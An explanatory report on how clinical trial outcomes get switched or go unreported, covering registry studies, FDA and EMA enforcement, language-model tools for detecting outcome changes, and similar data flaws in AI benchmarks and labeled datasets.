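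The kidney result may well be due to chance. If a trial tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. With ten outcomes, it is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). In the usual two-sided test, half of the false positives would make the drug look harmful, so the chance of at least one in the drug's favor is about 22 percent (1 − 0.975^10), nine times the 2.5 percent risk from the registered outcome alone. Outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but researchers can also choose among time points and definitions of improvement, which raises it.

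Medical journals have had rules against this for years. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) made advance registration a condition of publication, according to *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years* by Nelson, Tse and colleagues. Hundreds of journals also endorse CONSORT, a set of guidelines for trial reports. Under CONSORT, researchers may change their outcomes after a trial begins, but the article must declare and explain the change.

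### Fifty-eight letters to five journals

In late 2015, a team at the University of Oxford tested whether five leading journals followed these guidelines. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019, *COMPare*) checked all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks. They compared each article with a public protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, with the last registry entry from before the start. Whenever they found undeclared differences, they sent the journal a letter listing them.

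| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

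The project is best known for finding that 87 percent of the trials needed a correction letter. Primary outcomes changed less often than that, because most discrepancies involved secondary outcomes or extra ones. In the *New England Journal*, 27 of 28 primary outcomes were correct, yet 20 of the 22 trials needed a letter. Across all five journals, 13 of the 67 trials left out a primary outcome. The low percentages for *Annals* and the *BMJ* are based on only nine and four primary outcomes, respectively.

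The editors' replies help explain why the problem persists. The *New England Journal* said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and told the team that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and protocol. That comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial. Both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although they had published several unplanned ones. *JAMA* also considered inaccurate registry entries more of an issue for the people who oversee registries.

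The *Annals* editors made a better argument, that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor or wrong and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT already allows researchers to replace a bad outcome if they tell the reader. In the *Annals* trials, researchers identified only 6 percent of new outcomes as new.

Comparing outcomes is also hard enough that experts make mistakes. In a hepatitis C trial, *New England Journal* editors insisted that a table contained an outcome the team had marked as missing. But the table gave virus levels in the fourth week of treatment, and the registered outcome was the level four weeks after treatment ended.

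Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in a companion paper also titled *COMPare*, analyzed the replies of 20 research teams to the 23 published letters. One team argued that it had fixed its outcomes before anyone saw which patients had received which treatment. Goldacre and colleagues count this argument as an error because CONSORT requires researchers to declare any change made after the trial starts. Still, the argument has some statistical force, since researchers can't pick an outcome for its result before seeing the result. But outsiders have to take the researchers' word for when they first saw who had received which treatment. In this case outsiders also had to choose between plans, because the registry held two different sets of outcomes, from February and July 2015, and neither matched the June protocol.

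Another team objected that the Oxford team had counted its depression and anxiety scores separately for each follow-up visit, which produced 21 undeclared outcomes from one table. Counting this way follows CONSORT, but it makes an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial sound worse than it is.

The Oxford team was judging replies to its own letters, so its description of some arguments as "rhetoric" should be read with caution. Its counts are easier to trust because it posted online its working for every trial. The team learned of two errors among 756 discrepancies, though others may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

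### Trials published in 2024

COMPare covered prominent journals over a few weeks. For *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues took a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024 across all journals and medical fields. Only 69 of them, or 53 percent, had registered in advance, even with a grace period of almost 30 days. Of those 69, 24 had a substantially different primary outcome in the article than in the registration, 37 had the same one, and eight did not state it clearly enough in either the registration or the article.

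A reader could therefore confirm for only 37 of the 130 trials, or 28 percent, that the reported primary outcome was the planned one. Most of the trials without advance registration were either registered late, typically by almost two years, or published with no mention of registration. Twenty-four of the trials without advance registration appeared in journals whose instructions required it.

The 35 percent rate of changed outcomes comes from a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be between 24 and 47 percent. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies that found a similar median rate of 31 percent. Definitions of a change vary across the studies, so the figures can't establish a trend, but there is little reason in them to think the problem has gone away.

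### Changes inside the registry

A researcher who wants the registry to match the article can edit the registry. Suppose the blood-pressure team replaces "systolic blood pressure" with "kidney function" in its ClinicalTrials.gov entry after the last patient's final visit, then publishes an article about kidney function:

| Date | Document | Primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023, before the first patient | First registry entry | Systolic blood pressure |
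| June 2024, after the last measurement | Edited registry entry | Kidney function |
| November 2024 | Journal article | Kidney function |

The article matches the current entry, and the switch appears only in the entry's version history, which ClinicalTrials.gov displays less prominently.

*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,746 randomized trials with published results, all completed at German university medical centers between 2009 and 2017. The researchers downloaded every version of each trial's registry entry, and two reviewers compared the entry at the start of the trial with those at completion, at publication and at the time of the study. The primary outcome changed at least once in 393 trials, or 23 percent. It changed between completion and publication in 159 trials and after publication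 in 131.

The researchers then read the articles from a random sample of 292 of these trials. They classed a change as major if it added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped its rank with that of a secondary one. Minor changes affected details, such as measuring after 48 hours instead of 24.

| Where the primary outcome changed | Any change | Major change |
|---|---|---|
| Between the latest registry entry and the article | 41% | 18% |
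| Only between versions of the registry entry | 14% | 4% |
| Either | 55% | 23% |

Comparing each article with only the latest registry entry would have missed 41 of the 161 trials with a change, or about a quarter. Most earlier studies either made only this comparison or did not report which version they used, so they probably undercounted changes. An AI developer who downloads only the current entries would wrongly label those 41 trials as faithful to their plans.

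Only two of the 161 articles disclosed a change. One explained that some primary outcomes would appear in a separate article, and the other described the new outcome as a "more sensitive and direct measurement". The researchers checked only the main article for each trial, where CONSORT requires the disclosure, so a few others may have disclosed changes elsewhere.

The number of edits to a registry entry is a poor guide to honesty, because a researcher can report a different outcome in the article without ever changing the entry. Companies changed the primary outcome in the registry in 47 percent of trials, compared with 14 percent for other sponsors. Holst and colleagues suggest that companies may simply keep their entries up to date. This is plausible, because the study found no clear link between the type of sponsor and mismatches between the latest entry and the article.

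Late registration can also hide changes of outcome, because researchers can enter the outcome they already intend to report. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, an earlier study of trials in leading journals, found major changes to the entries of 20 of the 31 trials that had registered before recruiting patients, but only 11 of the 118 that had registered afterwards.

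### Amendment, vagueness or gaming

Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome. In early 2020, for example, people designing COVID-19 trials knew very little about the disease. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of 212 trials had switched primary outcomes, and that researchers justified the switch in the article for 16 of them. A smaller study of the early pandemic, *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, found justifications for eight of 19 changes made in the registry. Most changes in both studies went unexplained, but the share justified was much higher than the 1 percent among the German trials, perhaps because the reasons were easy to explain.

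Vague registration causes more confusion. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, examined 538 outcomes that researchers had registered before their trials began. Only 12.8 percent were completely defined. For example, researchers comparing two arthritis drugs registered the share of patients with "no radiographic progression" on a spine score, but did not specify how much a score could rise and still count as no progression. If patients' scores typically rise by one or two points, limits of zero and two could give very different results.

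A reviewer who finds a cutoff in the article but not in the registry may count this as a change or as a harmless clarification. That choice greatly affects the share of trials counted as having changed their outcomes. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* found at least one change it counted as substantive in 94 percent of 54 trials. The most common type was a clarification or more detailed definition, in 61 percent of trials, while 19 percent completely redefined an outcome. But a clarification isn't always harmless, because the researchers might have tried several cutoffs and reported the one with the best result. If the registry entry is vague, they can do this without contradicting it.

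Timing is the best evidence of whether researchers changed an outcome for a legitimate reason or to get a better result. If they changed it before anyone had seen the results by treatment group, they can't have chosen the new outcome because of its result. The registry dates every version, but Holst and colleagues could not tell when each team had finished collecting and checking its data, so even a change after the completion date might have come before the analysis. A dated protocol would often resolve the question, but only 29 of the 67 COMPare trials had a public one from before the trial, and according to Ying and colleagues, researchers usually upload protocols to ClinicalTrials.gov along with the results.

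*Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, published in the *BMJ*, examined 124 studies that compared treated and untreated patients without assigning the treatments at random. All were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov within a month of starting. Sixty of them (48 percent) switched primary outcomes, and only two of those included an explanation. In 57 of the 60, the switch involved more than dropping an outcome, so its direction could be assessed. In 44 of those 57 (77 percent), the switch favored statistical significance, because the investigators had promoted or introduced a significant outcome or demoted one that was not significant.

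Few of these switches only reworded the registered outcome. *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions*, an earlier summary of the project by Song, Jespersen and colleagues, reported that 21 of 29 new primary outcomes differed from the registered ones in what the researchers measured. The 77 percent is hard to interpret precisely because some switches would favor significance even if the researchers had ignored the results. If most outcomes in these studies were significant, for instance, a new primary outcome picked at random would usually be significant too. The figure is good evidence of bias across the group, but it doesn't show which of the 44 teams chose their outcomes because of the results.

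### Suspicious patterns in p-values

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If many of them nudged disappointing results past that threshold, registered p-values would cluster unnaturally just below it. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani looked for this clustering in about 7,600 primary results of drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov (*P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, 2020). They did not find it, although earlier studies of academic journals had.

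In phase III, the large trials on which the FDA mainly bases its approvals, they did find that the number of results from smaller companies jumped at the threshold and stayed high beyond it, as one would expect if some companies had left unfavorable results unreported. The share of significant results in company-sponsored trials also rose from 46 percent in phase II, the smaller trials that come before, to 71 percent in phase III, while it stayed at 35 percent for universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

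Much of that rise has an innocent explanation. Companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II, so the drugs that reach phase III are better than average. Adda and colleagues linked each drug's phase II and phase III trials and estimated how much of the rise this selection would produce. Selection explained nearly all of the rise for the ten largest companies, but only part of it for smaller ones, which have less reputation to lose and may depend on a single drug.

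*Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) used 10,120 primary results to compare trials registered by their start date with trials registered later. Only the late group had a jump at the 5 percent significance threshold. The difference remained when comparing trials by the same sponsor, so honest companies registering on time does not fully explain it. Secondary outcomes, which matter less to a drug's approval, had no jump in either group.

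The researchers left out 25 trials by Colgate-Palmolive because 137 of the company's 150 results had a p-value of exactly 0.05. The company had presumably meant "0.05 or less", but the registry's checks let the entries through. Including those trials would have put a spike in the chart at the threshold, which looked like manipulation and could have led to a false finding of misconduct.

These tests also miss the most effective kind of switching. If the blood-pressure team drops an outcome with a p-value of 0.40 and promotes one with a p-value of 0.001, neither result is near the threshold. A smooth chart for trials registered in advance therefore suggests that results weren't nudged past the threshold, but it doesn't show that researchers kept to their planned outcomes.

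### Did registration end the run of positive heart trials?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence that registration works. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

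Kaplan and Irvin argue that researchers had previously been free to pick their best result. They found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been able to call that measure primary, as many as 14 of the 25 trials could have claimed success, or 56 percent, which is almost the same as the earlier rate.

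The main objection is that registration coincides perfectly with publication date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a few possibilities. The later trials were no more likely to compare the new treatment with an effective existing drug, which would have been a harder test. Industry involvement was very common in the later trials, but that should have pushed the results the other way. It is harder to rule out that researchers had already found the most effective heart drugs, or that ordinary care had improved so much that new treatments had less to add. Approvals of new cardiovascular drugs had been falling since about 1998.

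The type of outcome also changed. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Drugs can improve such measures more easily than they can prevent deaths. But successes also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from seven of 14 to one of 21, so the change in outcomes does not explain the fall.

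A bigger problem for the causal claim is that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Most of those teams must have registered after their trials had begun. Registering late could still have stopped them from switching outcomes once they saw the results, but registration is supposed to commit researchers to an outcome before the trial starts. The 8 percent may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 very large trials from many fields, or 28 percent.

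Registration probably explains some of the fall in positive heart trials, but these data can't show how much. Decker and Ottaviani's evidence is less dramatic but more convincing, because they compared trials that sponsors registered on time with trials that the same sponsors registered late. This wasn't an experiment either, since the sponsors chose which trials to register on time.

### Language models as checkers

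Holst and colleagues read articles for only 292 trials because the work is slow. *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, presented in 2025 by Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare registry versions for 27,227 trials of FDA-regulated drugs. All the trials had registered in advance and started between 2008 and 2022. The model found meaningful changes to the primary outcomes in 40.7 percent of the trials between their start and their final registry entry. The researchers labeled 100 records by hand to test the model.

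| Type of change | Share of trials | F1 score against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome added | 14.1% | 0.88 |
| Outcome removed | 11.5% | 0.81 |
| Outcome substantially modified | 33.4% | 0.67 |

The most common finding is also the least reliable. An F1 score of 0.67 could mean that a third of the modifications the model flags are not real, and that it misses a third of the real ones. Those errors would cancel out in the total count, so the overall rate could be about right even though many individual labels are wrong. Such a tool is good enough to estimate how common changes are, but not to accuse a particular research team of making one.

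More recent trials were less likely to have changes, as in the German study. This may be real progress, but recent trials have also had less time to accumulate edits.

A more elaborate method did much better. An early version of the work, *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, by Ying, Vorland and colleagues, reported accuracy of 87 to 95 percent in detecting changes to the separate elements of an outcome, such as its time point. In the full study, published in July 2026, Ying and colleagues had three OpenAI models break each outcome into its elements, match the outcomes in the last entry from before the trial began with those in the latest entry, and compare them element by element. They used the answer that at least two of the models gave. In 150 trials, the method detected 97 percent of the outcomes that had changed, and 95 percent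 of the outcomes it flagged had in fact changed.

That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 84 percent of the matched outcomes had changed in some way, and a program that always answered "changed" would have been right that often. The method's results on the changes that matter most for switching are more persuasive. It found every outcome that had moved between primary and secondary, 96 percent of those that had disappeared and 98 percent of those that were new. However, the human reviewers saw one model's answers while they worked and may sometimes have deferred to them.

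The three models together cost about $2.23 per trial, so checking all 27,227 drug trials would cost roughly $61,000. The human reviewers needed about 27 minutes per trial just to check a model's work, which would come to more than 12,000 hours for the same trials. A registry could also run the method before a trial begins and ask the researchers to supply a missing cutoff or time point, which would leave less to dispute later.

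These tests compared one registry entry with another. Matching an entry to a journal article is harder, even for people. Agreement among Holst and colleagues' reviewers was 0.81 when they compared registry versions but only 0.46 when they compared the registry with articles, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One reason is that 48 of the 292 articles did not explicitly name a primary outcome.

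Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) tested part of this harder task in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*. They gave small open models 2,496 pairs of outcomes from trial articles, one described as primary and the other as reported, and asked whether the two matched. Three models voting together were right 90 percent of the time, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right 79 percent of the time. The three models' F1 score was 0.78, below the 0.87 to 0.90 achieved by older models specially trained on an easier version of the data. About one in ten of the models' explanations contained something invented, which would be a serious flaw in a tool that helps editors question authors.

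Larger current models would probably do better, but the answer key depends on debatable choices. The person who labeled the pairs treated "blood pressure" and "systolic BP" as different outcomes, because the second is narrower, but accepted "glycaemic control" as a match for a specific blood-sugar test. Even matching every pair correctly would not show why an outcome had changed. Ying and colleagues' method does not distinguish changes made before the researchers saw their data from changes made afterward, so a person still has to judge whether a change was justified.

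## What happens when reporting is required but seldom enforced?

Most sponsors of clinical trials in the United States submit their results, though the government has apparently never fined one for failing to. But the FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting law had no results submitted to ClinicalTrials.gov. It counted trials that tested an FDA-regulated product, had a US connection and were past their reporting deadline, and left out those the law exempts, such as small feasibility studies of devices.

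Unlike a switched outcome, a missing result leaves a reader nothing to compare with the registered plan.

### From an email to a daily fine

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The messages asked for voluntary compliance and imposed no penalty. In a statement to *Undark* magazine, reproduced by TranspariMED, the agency called this its first broad, targeted email campaign on the subject. It had automated the emails because formal action requires staff to review each case. The formal process has three steps:

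1. The FDA sends a pre-notice, a letter that describes a possible violation and asks the sponsor to correct it within 30 days.
2. If the FDA reviews the trial again and decides that the sponsor did break the law, it issues a notice of noncompliance. It posts the notice on its website and sends a copy to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the registry's parent agency, according to AGG's *Open Up Your Eyes*, a law firm's guide.
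3. The FDA can then seek a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each day the violation continues beyond 30 days after the notice. A sponsor that held out for another 100 days could owe $1.01 million, before adjustment for inflation.

| Step | Number so far |
|---|---|
| Email reminder | More than 2,200 recipients, in March 2026 |
| Pre-notice | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | At least 10 from April 2021 to October 2026 |
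| Fine | None known |

Wicks and Clissold (2026) counted the pre-notices and the first eight notices in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. Russo (2026) reported on November 25, in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, that two more notices had gone to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties showed no fine for any of the first eight, and TranspariMED still reported in the November update of its account that the agency had never imposed one.

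Duchesnay's case shows how slowly the process can move. The company had tested Diclegis, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents. In June 2022 it entered results in the registry's submission system but did not finish submitting them. The FDA sent its pre-notice almost four years later, on March 17, 2026, and its notice about seven months after that, in October. Because the pre-notice came before the mass email, the October notice is not evidence that the FDA has begun to punish sponsors who ignored the email.

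The FDA had issued 58 pre-notices by April 2021, according to RAPS, and 149 by March 2024, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, so the rate has risen from about seven a year to about 40. At 40 a year, the agency would need 75 years to send one for each of 3,000 trials.

In 2023, the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) asked the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who still did not comply. The FDA (2024) refused both requests. It said software cannot reliably identify which trials the law covers, so its staff have to read confidential documents about each one. To impose a fine, the agency must prove the violation, if necessary at a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the sponsor can then appeal to a government board and a federal court. The agency also has to weigh this work against its other inspections and investigations.

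The FDA probably sends few pre-notices because it is hard to identify which trials the law covers. That difficulty does not explain the absence of fines after a notice, because by then the FDA has already determined that the sponsor broke the law. A likelier reason is that sponsors usually comply after receiving a notice. By December 2023 the agency had issued five notices, and all five cases had been resolved. The FDA could still have imposed a fine of up to $10,000 in each case, but it takes corrective action into account and prefers to avoid litigation.

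### Why counts of missing results differ

The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford runs an independent tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists overdue trials by name, ranks sponsors and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. TranspariMED cites an estimate from "a widely used independent tracking tool", presumably this one, that 21.5 percent of trials are missing results. That is about eight percentage points below the FDA's figure.

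Part of the difference may come from how each source decides which trials the law covers. An outside tracker has to judge from public entries, whereas the FDA can consult its confidential files. But the agency told *Undark* that it found the trials by searching ClinicalTrials.gov, so its 29.6 percent may also include trials the law does not cover.

The FDA told *Undark* that it had looked for trials more than a year past the final data collection for their primary outcome. Unless it removed trials with a valid extension, such as those allowed while a sponsor seeks approval for a drug, it counted some lawful delays as missing results, which would also raise its figure. The two counts may cover different years. The Oxford tracker covers results due after January 2018, while the FDA's announcement does not give a period.

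The National Library of Medicine also reviews submitted results before publishing them. If a table reports outcomes for 120 patients in a trial that enrolled 100, for instance, the sponsor has to explain or correct the numbers and resubmit them. Meanwhile, the public may see no results. Some of the FDA's March emails concerned trials that may have been stuck at this stage. A tracker that counted only posted results would list more trials as missing results than the FDA, which counts submissions, so the review cannot explain why the independent figure is lower.

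The FDA gave a much more favorable picture in its 2024 reply to UAEM, reporting that more than 430 of its inspections since 2017 had found few violations of the registry rules. The 29.6 percent figure is more credible as a measure of the whole registry, because inspectors do not choose sponsors at random. They probably spend more time on companies seeking product approval, which have strong reasons to keep their paperwork in order.

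Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, cataloged 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that sponsors took more than a year on average to make results public. Some sponsors would have had permission to wait, so the average does not show that the typical sponsor broke the law. But an AI dataset built from a single download of the registry will miss every result posted afterwards.

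A result missing from the registry may be available elsewhere. The drug company Accuitis received a notice in July 2021 over a 36-patient trial of a treatment for the skin condition rosacea. A medical journal had recently published the results, but the law requires them in the registry as well. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, says one reason for this requirement is that journal articles often make results look more positive than they were. A developer could fill some of the registry's gaps from journals, but would have to check for altered outcomes.

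### How correct records can mislead

Suppose 1,000 trials are due to report and half have favorable results. Sponsors post 80 percent of the favorable results and 60.8 percent of the unfavorable ones. These rates are invented, but chosen so that the total missing matches the FDA's 29.6 percent.

| | Favorable | Unfavorable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials due to report | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Results posted | 400 | 304 | 704 |
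| Results missing | 100 | 196 | 296 |

Of the 704 posted results, 57 percent are favorable, compared with 50 percent of all the trials. A sampling audit of the 704 records could miss this bias, since each record may be accurate. Collecting more trials would not remove the bias, because ten times as many trials with the same posting rates would still give 57 percent.

The size of the bias depends on whether unfavorable results are more likely to go missing, not just on how many results are missing. If 1,000 trials produced 500 favorable and 500 unfavorable results, sponsors might post 704 of them. If they posted both kinds at the same rate, half of the posted results would be favorable, the same share as in the full set. If they posted every favorable result, 71 percent of the posted results would be favorable.

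FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of suppressing trial results, but the agency's announcement gives no figures to support this. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who write about FDA regulation, accept that suppression may happen in a limited number of cases, but in their experience most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion over who is responsible, or the original sponsor having disappeared. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) cites two lawyers at Hogan Lovells who say that sponsors often do not know about the duty to report, or focus on journal publication and forget the registry. Lawyers who advise sponsors have some reason to take a charitable view, but they also know the cases directly.

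Even if the lawyers are right, the missing results could still come disproportionately from failed drugs. A small company is more likely to close if its only drug fails, and then nobody is left to post the results. The FDA told UAEM that it had closed some cases without getting the results because the company no longer existed. Staff are also more likely to forget a deadline for an abandoned drug than for one they hope to sell. Adda and colleagues found an excess of significant phase III results at smaller companies, which fits this pattern.

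Because the registry lists many of the trials with missing results, its users can calculate how far the posted results might mislead. In the example, the share of trials with favorable results would be 40 percent if all 296 missing results were unfavorable and 69.6 percent if all were favorable. This range is wide but includes the true figure of 50 percent. A developer who deletes the trials without results before training a model loses the information needed to calculate it.

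### What makes sponsors report

Critics of the FDA most often ask for fines. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania told *The New York Times* that the agency should "just drop the hammer on this". Christopher Morten, a law professor who led UAEM's petition, worried that the emails might be "more symbolic than substantive". But there are no known fines to study, so there is no direct evidence of how well they would work. TranspariMED reported in *French health groups challenge public funders INSERM and CNRS* (2018) that the FDA was preparing to impose some. National medicines regulators in the European Union can also punish sponsors for missing results, but in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, TranspariMED was still asking when the first of them would fine a company.

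The threat of a fine seems to work on sponsors who take it seriously. Acceleron Pharma received the first notice in April 2021 and submitted its results within a day, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Notice Threatens Second Sponsor with Heavy Fines*. Accuitis had shown no sign of complying when it received its notice, nine months after its pre-notice. The FDA has sent so few notices that most sponsors with missing results have had little reason to expect one.

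Research funders could pressure universities more easily than the FDA can, because they already decide who gets new grants. UAEM notes that the NIH can withhold or deny money to researchers who have not reported earlier trials. According to TranspariMED, the NIH announced in 2018 that such researchers would no longer receive grants. The announcement does not show that the agency has refused anyone money or that reporting improved as a result.

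France may provide a better test. Within three years, sponsors there had posted results for only 21 percent of public-sector trials completed in 2021, compared with 69 percent of private-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). In May 2025, a working group appointed by the French Ministry of Research (2025) warned that such gaps can lead to wrong decisions on health policy, and urged everyone involved in clinical research to post results promptly. The Greater Paris University Hospitals then began a program to post, by 2028, the results of all the trials they fund. More recently, a French ministry cut funding to researchers who fail to register and report trials, according to TranspariMED. If the public-sector rate rises sharply over the next few years, that will be good evidence that pressure from governments and funders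 works, though it won't separate the effect of one from the other.

The French figures also make Makary's emphasis on companies look one-sided. Kelland (2018) reported for Reuters that most major drug companies across the European Union were close to complying with the reporting rules in 2018, while most major academic institutions were not. Almost half of all trials on the EU register had no results then. Public rankings may embarrass a company that has staff to deal with regulators, but a university may first need to find out which of its doctors ran the trial and whether they still work there.

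The most encouraging recent evidence concerns reminders. In May 2026, a study found that half of the medicine trials in Europe were violating a new transparency law. Twenty health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in June, and the agency announced measures in July. Bruckner (2026) reports in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that the European registry automatically reminds sponsors before results are due, on the deadline and afterwards. Since the summer, sponsors can also choose to get these reminders by email. The EMA also tells national regulators which results are overdue, which one regulator had been unable to find out a few months earlier. By November, the agency's latest figures showed less than 10 percent of due results missing.

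Going from half to less than a tenth in six months would be a remarkable success, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. A sponsor that posts its results late has broken the law, but its results are no longer missing. The EMA also knows which sponsors have extensions, while outside researchers may not. Bruckner suggests that extensions may explain why an independent dashboard built in Poland shows a different compliance rate from the EMA's. The EMA also made several changes at once, under public pressure, so any improvement cannot be attributed to reminders alone.

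The European rate may also include some nearly empty reports. Regulators there do not seem to check whether an uploaded document contains everything the law requires, and earlier research found some that lacked basic outcome data. Such a document counts as a reported result even though readers can't learn from it whether the treatment worked. The American review delays publication, but it makes it harder for a sponsor to meet the requirement with an incomplete report.

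Sponsors also seem to report well when a regulator has asked for a particular study. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company run further studies, or accepts the company's commitment to run them. RAPS reported in July 2026 that companies had met these obligations for nearly nine in ten of these drugs, and had published the vast majority of the results in the registry or elsewhere. These companies already had a drug on the market and a continuing relationship with the agency, so the same approach might work less well for a university or a failing start-up.

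Bruckner expected the FDA's emails to bring in hundreds of missing results. TranspariMED, which had suggested this approach to the FDA, plans to request the list of recipients and check how many have since posted results. A large increase soon after March 30 would probably be due to the emails, but a smaller one would be harder to attribute to them because some late results arrive every month anyway. If the FDA had emailed a random half of the sponsors first and the rest six months later, it could have measured the effect directly at almost no extra cost.

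## Do the same failures appear in AI datasets and benchmarks?

They do, often at high rates. Auditors have found faults in at least a quarter of the questions they examined in several well-known AI benchmarks, including some that experts had already reviewed. Datasets built from official records inherit the errors and gaps in those records. Developers then add new errors when they fill in missing values or create labels that the records don't contain.

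### A benchmark built from tagged accounts

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether AI models detect contradictions in a company's financial statements. Panda took tagged figures from the annual reports of large US companies, made copies with one number changed in each, and asked the models whether the statements were consistent.

The project began with 50 companies and kept 43. Those it dropped were mainly financial holding companies that use different tags, or companies without the figures the test needed. Panda's method also excluded any company whose tagged figures already contradicted each other. This was sensible, because a model that flags such a filing may not have found the planted error. But these exclusions mean the error-detection test contains no known errors by real preparers and omits the companies whose tags were hardest to use.

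Some of the remaining companies had not tagged every figure. If total liabilities were missing, Panda calculated them by subtracting equity from assets, so the balance sheet always balances, even if a tag is wrong. Suppose Northfield has assets of $500 million and equity of $200 million, doesn't tag its liabilities, and tags its equity as $20 million by mistake. The calculation gives liabilities of $480 million instead of $300 million, and the dataset records the statements as free of errors. "Clean" in this benchmark therefore means consistent, which is close to formal validity. FinAuditing has a similar limit because its answers come from automatic rules.

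Panda planted each error by changing a figure by about 0.5 to 20 percent. Raising $532 million by 0.5 percent gives $534.66 million, which looks odd in a statement that otherwise shows whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 planted errors in the main comparison, and its explanations sometimes pointed to the odd decimals. After Panda rounded the changed figures to match the rest of the statement, the model found only 79 percent of the errors, so the perfect score had partly measured how easy the planted numbers were to spot. The model raised no false alarms on the 43 unaltered sets of statements in either version.

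Most of the other models had the opposite problem. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model called at least 41 of the 43 unaltered sets inconsistent. GPT-4.1's arithmetic was usually correct. For Cisco, it added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and objected that total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference was items such as prepaid expenses, which the benchmark's shortened statements left out. Panda's instructions also gave the models a checklist of sums, some of which can't add up when lines are missing. As Panda acknowledges, the false alarms partly reflect the instructions, so they are weak evidence that these models can't check accounts.

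### Who decides that a trial succeeded?

ClinicalTrials.gov records whether a trial finished, but it has no field for whether the treatment worked. Developers who want to predict success from a trial's design have to create that label themselves.

*Automatically Labeling Clinical Trial Outcomes* (2024) describes CTO, a large dataset of such labels. For each trial, a statistical model combines several clues into a single label, success or failure. The clues include GPT's reading of the published abstract, links between trials, the company's stock price, and the trial's sites and amendments.

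The clues also have weaknesses. A stock can fall for reasons unrelated to the trial. Companies may amend their entries often just to keep them up to date, as Holst and colleagues suggested. If researchers have switched outcomes, the abstract GPT reads will present the new outcome as the main one, and the label may record a success on a test the researchers never planned.

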